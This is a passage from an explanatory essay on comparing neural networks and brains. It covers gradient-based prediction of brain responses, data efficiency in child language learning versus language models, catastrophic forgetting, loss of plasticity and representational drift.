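Activations show what a network is computing, and gradients show how training would change it. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether brain activity resembles both. They reasoned that if the brain uses a form of backpropagation, it should have activity related to the gradients. They expected this activity to come after the ordinary response to a picture and to move from higher brain areas to lower ones.

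They used two existing datasets. One came from fMRI, which locates activity well but tracks it slowly. The other came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields outside the head and tracks activity much faster but locates it less precisely.

| | Natural Scenes Dataset | THINGS-MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Method | fMRI | MEG |
| People | 8 | 4 |
| Pictures | 10,000 per person | 22,500 |
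| Time per picture | 4 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| What people had to do | Recognise pictures they had seen before | Keep their eyes still |

The main network was the small version of DINOv3, which learns from pictures without labels. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. For every picture, the researchers computed the activations of each of the 12 layers and the gradient of the loss. Because the gradients had about 4 million entries, the researchers compressed both gradients and activations to 300 numbers, then used ridge regression to predict the brain responses from them.

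Gradients from DINOv3 and seven other vision models predicted brain responses measured with fMRI and MEG. Combining gradients with activations gave better predictions than activations alone. The improvement was largest in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after a picture appeared.

The gradients did not match brain regions in the order that backpropagation would predict. The researchers found the layer of DINOv3 that best predicted each region, first using activations and then using gradients. With activations, regions farther from V1 tended to match deeper layers (the correlation between distance from V1 and layer depth was 0.35). With gradients, the correlation was −0.27, so regions closer to V1 tended to match deeper layers. If each region received the errors for its own layer, this correlation should also have been positive.

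The timing of the gradients' match with the MEG signal was also wrong. The activations of early layers matched the signal sooner than those of later layers, as expected. But the gradients of all the layers matched it best at the same moment, instead of one after another from the last layer back to the first. The match with the final layer's activations also peaked at that moment.

The correlations of 0.35 for activations and −0.27 for gradients relate a region's distance from V1 to the layer that best predicts it, and are not encoding scores. They include only the third of regions that DINOv3's activations predicted best. Both are fairly weak, since distance from V1 accounts for about 12% of the variation in the best layer for activations and 7% for gradients. The gradient correlation only just reached statistical significance. Raugel and colleagues report a similar pattern for all eight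 models combined.

The success of gradients in predicting brain responses is weak evidence that the brain computes them. A gradient depends on the picture, as an activation does, so it can contain information about the picture that a linear formula couldn't extract from the compressed activations. The mismatch in order is more informative, but it counts mainly against the idea that the brain sends errors back through its areas one after another. In the model by Max and colleagues, for example, errors flow all the time, so there might not be a separate backward wave.

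The experiments also did not require people to learn new categories from feedback. Raugel and colleagues describe the recordings as passive viewing, although the fMRI task involved memory. If the brain sends strong error signals mainly when it has something to correct, the recordings may contain few of them. Any error signals they do contain could relate to a different goal from DINOv3's. Neither fMRI nor MEG can isolate activity in the apical dendrites or error cells where several theories place these signals.

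Comparisons based on passive viewing can also overstate how well a network matches the brain. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with two macaques that saw the same 1,320 pictures both passively and while telling objects apart. The match was worse during the task, even though many such networks are built to recognise objects.

### Predicting the network from the brain

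An encoding score can be high even if much of the network has no counterpart in the brain. Suppose a network has two unrelated units, and a neuron's response always equals the activation of the first. The network then predicts the neuron perfectly. But the neuron predicts the first unit perfectly and the second not at all, so on average it explains only half of the variance in the units.

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026) tested how well network units predict neurons in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, and how well those neurons predict the units. Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Neurons from different monkeys predicted each other about equally well.

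According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), monkeys saw 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object in natural or artificial scenes, and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings. The parts of a network that matched the brain also predicted behaviour better than the other parts. This suggests that a network can solve the same task partly with features the brain doesn't use.

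Electrodes record only a small sample of neurons, so the unpredictable units might correspond to unrecorded cells. The comparison between monkeys makes this less likely, since those recordings were also incomplete. But two monkeys have the same kind of brain and similar recordings, whereas a network may have far more units than there are recorded neurons. Muzellec and Kar report that the reverse score depends on the number of dimensions in a network's features, the network's training goal, and its resistance to misleading changes in the input.

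### Lazy and rich learning in people

The lazy regime leaves a network's internal representations almost unchanged, while the rich regime adapts them to the task, so the two should produce different patterns of activity. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022), Flesch, Juechems and colleagues looked for these patterns in people. Participants saw pictures of trees and learned which trees would grow well in each of two gardens. Growth depended on how leafy a tree was in one garden and on how many branches it had in the other.

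In an idealised example, two trees both have a leafiness of 2, but their branchiness is 1 and −1. A lazy network keeps both features in both gardens, so it represents the trees as (2, 1) and (2, −1), a distance of 2 apart. A rich network drops the feature that doesn't matter in each garden. Both trees become (2, 0) in the garden where leafiness matters, and they become (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the garden where branchiness matters. The rich network therefore represents leafiness and branchiness along separate directions, which keeps the two tasks from interfering.

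In the simulations, networks that started with large weights learned faster, while those that started with small weights developed the rich pattern and were more robust to noise. Human fMRI responses in frontal and parietal areas matched the rich pattern better, as did older recordings from macaque prefrontal cortex.

These findings suggest that human representations adapt to the task. However, the brain might produce the same pattern by directing attention to the relevant feature in each garden, without changing the connections that carry information about leaves and branches. The scans also show people's representations only after learning, so they can't establish whether people reached them from anything like small starting weights, or by gradient descent.

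### Do different networks converge?

If very different networks learn similar representations, it would be less surprising for a brain to share them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argue that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, even when their architectures, goals, or kinds of training data differ. They think this happens because all these networks model the same world, and few representations are good enough for many tasks at once.

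"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to one another than those that did badly. Better language models were also more similar to image networks. The paper measured similarity as the share of nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. If three of the ten pictures closest to a given picture in one network are also among the ten closest in another, the score for that picture is 0.3.

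The highest alignment scores between language and image networks were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with large differences still to explain. They also acknowledged that some information in pictures is hard to put into words, and that some information in words is hard to show in a picture, which limits how far the two kinds of network could converge.

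The networks may also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world. Most of them learn by backpropagation, use one of a few architectures and train on overlapping data from the internet. Comparing networks with brains is a more independent test, but the evidence is mixed. In the comparison with human IT, all nine architectures did about equally well once researchers had trained them and adjusted the importance of their features to fit the brain data. The networks could have converged, or the adjustment could have hidden their differences. Any convergence is incomplete, because in the reverse test the activity of neurons couldn't be used to predict some of the networks' units.

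Brains differ from one another, so it is also hard to say how similar a network and a brain should be. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) points out that matching units one to one is too strict to work across a population of animals. Linear regression allows for individual differences, but a more flexible method may be worse at telling good models from bad ones. The paper describes the right choice of method as unclear.

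### From similar activity to a similar learning process

Similar activity in trained networks and brains is evidence for a shared learning process only if other processes would be less likely to produce it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the brain learns by something close to backpropagation. If the observed similarity had a 90% chance of arising with such learning and an 80% chance without it, their confidence should rise only to 53%. If the chance without it were 10%, their confidence should rise to 90%.

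Several results suggest that other processes can produce a good match. The 2014 networks that predicted IT had randomly drawn weights and came from a search for high performance. If Huh and colleagues are right, the tasks and the data also push very different systems towards similar representations, so a match would reveal little about how the network or the brain learned. Raugel and colleagues found that activations followed the order of the brain's visual areas but gradients did not, as one would expect if networks and brains shared representations but learned them differently.

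Comparing how activity changes with learning gives better evidence. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) compared IT responses in three adult macaques trained to tell eight objects apart with those in three untrained macaques. Individual sites in the trained monkeys were 63% more selective for particular objects, and a linear readout could identify the objects more accurately. The untrained monkeys' IT also contained enough information to perform the task, but extracting it took about twice as many recording sites.

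The researchers then took networks already trained on large image collections and trained them further on the monkeys' 800 pictures. This produced 660 networks with different architectures and training settings. They kept the 208 that performed about as well as the monkeys and examined the layer in each that best matched IT. In 59 of these networks, the changes were as large as those in the monkeys on all three measures: selectivity, how strongly activity grouped by object, and how well a linear readout could identify the objects. The networks also correctly predicted that trained IT would carry more information about properties other than an object's identity, such as its position.

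This is evidence that learning changes IT in ways that improve performance, much as gradient descent would. Sörensen and colleagues describe the changes as "well-approximated by gradient descent", which is weaker than saying the brain computes gradients. Some of the simulated rules described earlier, such as feedback alignment, can reduce the error without following the gradient exactly, and might produce similar changes in IT.

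The study compared different monkeys after training, so it did not record how any one animal's IT changed step by step. All 208 networks learned by gradient descent and performed at the monkeys' level, but 149 of them failed to reproduce at least one of the three changes.

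## Studies of learning over long periods: amount of data, order and forgetting

Children learn to talk from far less language than the enormous amounts of text used to train language models. This counts against the weight account's claim that learning takes a large dataset. What a network or an animal learns from an experience also depends on when the experience comes and on earlier learning.

### How much language a child hears

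*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that a child is exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year. At the higher rate, a child has heard about 91 million words by age 13, which rounds up to 100 million.

Pythia, one of the open models whose features Bayazit and colleagues tracked, saw about 300 billion tokens in training. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word, which makes this about 230 billion words, or 2,300 times the child's total. Newer models use much more. Developers of the leading models rarely publish their totals, but the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion tokens for its open models:

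36 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 ≈ 28 trillion words

28 trillion words ÷ 100 million words ≈ 280,000

This figure is rough, partly because Qwen3's text covers 119 languages, which differ in their number of tokens per word. Estimates for people vary too. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 words a day, or about 142 million by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million by college age. Even with 350 million, the ratio would be about 80,000.

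Children also seem to learn faster as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow as a power of age:

odds ∝ age^κ

If κ (kappa) is 1, the odds that a child says a word grow in proportion to age. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five groups of children. A child with a 20% chance of saying a word at 20 months would have a 23% chance at 24 months if κ is 1, and a 63% chance if κ is 10.6.

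Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For these models κ was close to 1, so the kind of language children hear can't by itself explain the acceleration. But κ for children measures growth with age, and their memory and processing speed also mature over that time, so the result doesn't show how much of the acceleration comes from using earlier learning to learn more.

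### What models learn from a child-sized dataset

BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. One of its main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

A model can evidently learn much of English grammar without a huge dataset. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the top score on the English BLiMP grammar test was 80.75% in May 2026, on that year's BabyLM leaderboard for models trained on 100 million words. *Reading Without a Reader* reports 80.5% for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, after 230 billion words. The two tests may not have used exactly the same items, and BabyLM entrants can go through their text ten times.

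Limited training data harms other abilities more. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that some of the 32 models entered that year came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The organisers also found that the models had seen too little text to learn reliably from examples in a prompt. This fits the earlier finding that induction heads form after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, since ten passes through 100 million words is only 1 billion words.

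Many entrants tried to improve learning by changing the order of the text, for example by putting simple sentences first. This approach, called curriculum learning, was the most popular in 2025, but the most effective entries changed the architecture or the training objective instead. Frank also cites studies in which sorting speech addressed to children by the child's age or by simplicity did not help language models. Order seems to matter little when all the text is of one general kind, but it matters a great deal when training moves from one task to another.

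Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, describe one of the successful changes to the architecture. Ordinary attention copies information about an earlier word to the current position. Some heads in their model instead pass on a measure of how the two words relate and an abstract marker for the earlier word. The idea comes partly from experiments in which seven-month-old infants heard patterns such as ABA or ABB and recognised them in new syllables. With 10 million words of training text, these models did better on BLiMP than standard transformers, especially on agreement between subject and verb. The version trained on 100 million words ranked sixth of 55 entries in 2026 when the researchers wrote their paper.

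### Better learning or a head start?

The gap between children and models could mean that the brain's learning rule gets more from each experience. A single event can give a hippocampal cell a place field, whereas gradient descent usually takes many small steps. But storing one event is different from working out a grammar, and none of the simulated rules described earlier has been shown to save nearly this much data.

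Alternatively, evolution could have given the child's brain a layout that makes language easy to learn, much as a network's architecture affects what it can learn from a small dataset. The results of Brasoveanu and colleagues show that this is possible in principle, because their models still used backpropagation and needed no new learning rule.

One objection is that the genome is too small to hold much of a head start. Anthony Zador set out the arithmetic in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019):

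| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the genome | 3 billion letters × 2 bits | 6 billion bits |
| Connections in the brain | 100 billion cells × 1,000 synapses | 100 trillion synapses |
| Information needed to list them | 100 trillion synapses × 37 bits | 3,700 trillion bits |

Each letter of DNA has four possible values, so it can store 2 bits. Identifying one target cell out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits. A complete list of connections would therefore need about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold.

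The genome therefore cannot specify every connection, but it could still contain rules for making them. "Connect each cell to its 1,000 nearest neighbours" is a very short instruction, and it would determine 100 trillion connections. Zador concludes that the genome encodes such rules, and he argues that animals owe much of their ability to them rather than to clever learning. The genome is also far larger than the program that defines and trains a typical neural network. It has room for a detailed architecture and several learning rules, but not for the synaptic strengths of a trained brain.

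Children also take in much more than words. MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024) describes a network that learned to match some words to the objects they named. It was trained on 61 hours of video from one child's head camera, with 37,500 utterances. This shows that sight can help with learning word meanings, but naming objects is a small part of language. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) challenges researchers to build models that learn only from 863 hours of such video.

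So far, adding pictures has not helped much in BabyLM. In the category for text and images, no entry beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored well below them. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience, because a child can point at things, pick them up and ask about them. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard. As the amount of text grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text. One would expect this if children learn much of what words mean from the situations in which they hear them.

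A better learning rule, an inherited layout and richer input could all contribute to the gap. To separate their effects, researchers would have to change one while keeping the others fixed, which they can do in a network but not in a child.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that trains on one task and then another can lose the ability to do the first. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named this catastrophic interference in 1989, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. One of their networks learned sums that include a 1, such as 1 + 4, then forgot them as it learned sums that include a 2.

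A single linear unit with two weights is enough to produce the effect. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the target is 2. In task B, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the target is 0.

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Output for A (target 2) | Output for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B alternately | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

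Both tasks use w₁. Training on B lowers it from 1 to 0, which also cuts the output for A in half. The gradient for task B contains no information about A, so training does nothing to preserve the output for A. Raising the second weight to 2 would restore that output, but its input is 0 in task B, so its gradient is also 0.

The unit has enough weights for both tasks, as the last row shows. It forgets A because of the order of the examples. Mixing the tasks during training avoids the problem, which is one reason engineers normally shuffle a dataset. Forgetting also depends on the network's representation, as in the picture networks that Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained.

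### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a language model on a new task, which can make it worse at things it could do before. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

The study found that the best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's answers. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, one version of which is

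KL divergence = sum over answers of new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 50% of the time, gives one correct answer 40% of the time and gives a different correct answer 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning might remove the wrong answer and keep the correct ones in the same proportion, at 80% and 20%. The divergence from the original model is then 0.69. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that contains only the rarer correct answer would raise that answer to 100%, with a divergence of 2.30. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the second has moved much further from the original.

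In a small task with handwritten digits, forgetting followed the same curve against KL divergence for every training method used. A model trained by supervised learning to copy the answers of a reinforcement-learning model also forgot as little as the model it copied. This is good evidence that the target answers matter more than the algorithm. The result also resembles Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that training on text a model was already likely to produce changes fewer weights.

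*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. It notes that theory might suggest the opposite, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few good answers and could lose the rest. In a simplified model with bell-shaped curves, reinforcement learning did cause more forgetting in some cases when the original distribution had a single peak. When the distribution had several peaks, which is a better analogy for a language model, reinforcement learning was more likely to preserve the old ones.

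Larger models seem to forget less. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics with many settings. Scores for safety and helpfulness fell as the KL divergence grew, but less in the larger models. These results all come from fairly short fine-tuning runs, so they don't show what would happen over years of continuous training.

### When a network stops learning

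Continued training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting because the network does poorly on the current task rather than an old one.

Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They used ImageNet to make a long series of tasks, each requiring a network to tell two classes of picture apart. The network trained on 1,200 pictures per task and kept its weights from one task to the next. According to a 2023 preprint of the study, accuracy on new pictures from the current pair fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The later tasks were no harder, so a new network would have learned them better.

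One reason a network can become worse at learning after many tasks is that some of its ReLU units get stuck at 0. For example, if a unit's incoming weight is 1, its bias is −5 and its input is always between 0 and 1, its total is never higher than −4. The unit then outputs 0 for every input and its gradient is also 0, so training can't make it active again. More units can end up in this state as the network trains on more tasks. Weights can also grow so large that a training step of normal size hardly changes a unit's output.

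Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. As *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) explains, the method gives new starting weights to units that have contributed little recently, but only after they have had enough time to learn. This kept the original networks learning well. In the 2026 study, however, it generally did no better than the standard method at controlling simulated robots. Its researchers concluded that keeping old knowledge was the harder problem on these tasks.

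Abrupt task changes may also exaggerate the loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks could keep their plasticity when tasks changed gradually, and that blending one task into the next reduced this loss even when the tasks were very different. Other studies have tried to preserve plasticity by changing the units' activation functions, as in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025).

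In these experiments, the network learns less from new data as training continues, even though gradient descent keeps computing updates for its weights. A large dataset does not guarantee learning, because the effect of each example depends on how earlier training has changed the network.

### Fast and slow learning in the brain

People learn new things every day without losing everything they knew before. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995). In their theory, the hippocampus learns single events quickly and gives similar events very different patterns of activity, so the memories interfere less with each other. The cortex learns slowly and stores what many events have in common. The hippocampus later reactivates its memories, and the cortex learns from them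 a little at a time while also learning from other experiences.

Their main argument came from an artificial network that had learned some facts about plants and animals. They then added the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. Training the network only on the penguin damaged what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin with the old examples, the network learned the new facts more slowly but with little damage to the old ones. This is the same solution as alternating between tasks A and B above.

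Experiments in rats support part of the theory. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and McNaughton reported that place cells that had fired together while rats explored tended to fire together again when the rats slept, which is called replay. Much of it happens during ripples, short bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus. Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues (2009) used stimulation to interrupt ripples after rats had trained in a maze. These rats learned the maze more slowly than rats that received the same stimulation at other times. Ripples therefore help with learning, but interrupting them stops more than replay, so the experiment did not show that replay itself helps. It also did not show the cortex learning from mixed memories.

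The fast changes in the hippocampus described earlier would suit the rapid part of such a system. But the sticky-tape experiment found lasting one-trial learning that involved the striatum, so it is too simple to say that the hippocampus learns fast and the rest of the brain learns slowly.

Engineers use replay as well, usually by storing old examples and mixing them into new training data. *SoftModel* (2026) proposes a network that adds units while it is in use and relies on this kind of replay. An artificial network can store its examples exactly, while the brain has to reconstruct them. Nobody knows how accurate those reconstructions need to be.

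### Neural responses that drift

An animal's neural activity keeps changing even after it has finished learning a task, which researchers call representational drift. Laura Driscoll and colleagues (2017) recorded cells in the parietal cortex of mice that already ran a maze almost perfectly. Over days and weeks, the cells changed where in the maze they were most active. A formula that could estimate the mouse's position from one day's activity became less and less accurate on later days.

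Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, followed six mice in a figure-eight maze for 47 days and recorded more than 110,000 cells in four brain areas. The correlation between the activity patterns for the same place was 0.47 from one session to the next and 0.12 between the sessions furthest apart. The correlation halved about every 23 days, at a similar rate in all four areas.

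The relations between the patterns changed much less than the patterns themselves. An example with two cells and two arms of a maze shows how this can happen:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 1 minus cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm, day 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Right arm, day 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Left arm, day 30 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Right arm, day 30 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both cells have changed their preferred arm, but the distance between the two patterns is 2.8 on both days. Preserved distances are not enough to keep behaviour stable. A downstream cell that signalled "left" when the difference was positive would be right on day 1 and wrong on day 30. To stay correct, either its connections must change too, or it must respond to some part of the activity that doesn't drift.

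Several theories attribute drift to continuing changes in synapses. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* lists four of them:

- Noisy Hebbian learning moves the network among many equally good solutions.
- The network slowly shifts towards solutions in which fewer cells are active.
- New memories partly overwrite old ones.
- Synapses change at random, and Hebbian learning compensates.

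The two-weight chain shows how the first of these could work. Random changes to its weights that left their product the same would make the hidden activation drift without affecting the output.

*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes a mechanism by which drift could occur without synaptic change. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tested a simpler possibility, that the animal's behaviour is less stable than it looks. They tracked the eyes of 14 adults who viewed the same photographs in six sessions over several weeks. Where people looked differed more between viewings that were more sessions apart. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each photograph that a person had looked at less and fed the dimmed images to an image network with fixed weights. The network's activations drifted in all four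 of the layers they examined.

This shows that changes in gaze can produce something like drift, but not that they explain the drift in animals. In the mice that Peters and colleagues recorded, removing the effects of position, speed, acceleration and force slowed the drift only slightly: the correlation fell by half in about 28 days instead of 23. But those measurements did not include where the mice were looking. The reward also moved from one side of the maze to the other after the tenth session, so the task was not constant.

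A deployed language model's weights stay the same until its developers replace them, so the same input produces the same activations a month later, apart from tiny differences in hardware rounding. The model's answers can still vary because the software usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, and because a different conversation gives it a different input. Fixed weights prevent forgetting and drift, but they also prevent the model from keeping anything it learns from a prompt.

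If continuing synaptic change does cause drift, the brain alters many connections without visibly changing what the animal can do. A researcher who finds synaptic changes over a week of training therefore needs to compare them with changes in an animal that learned nothing new.
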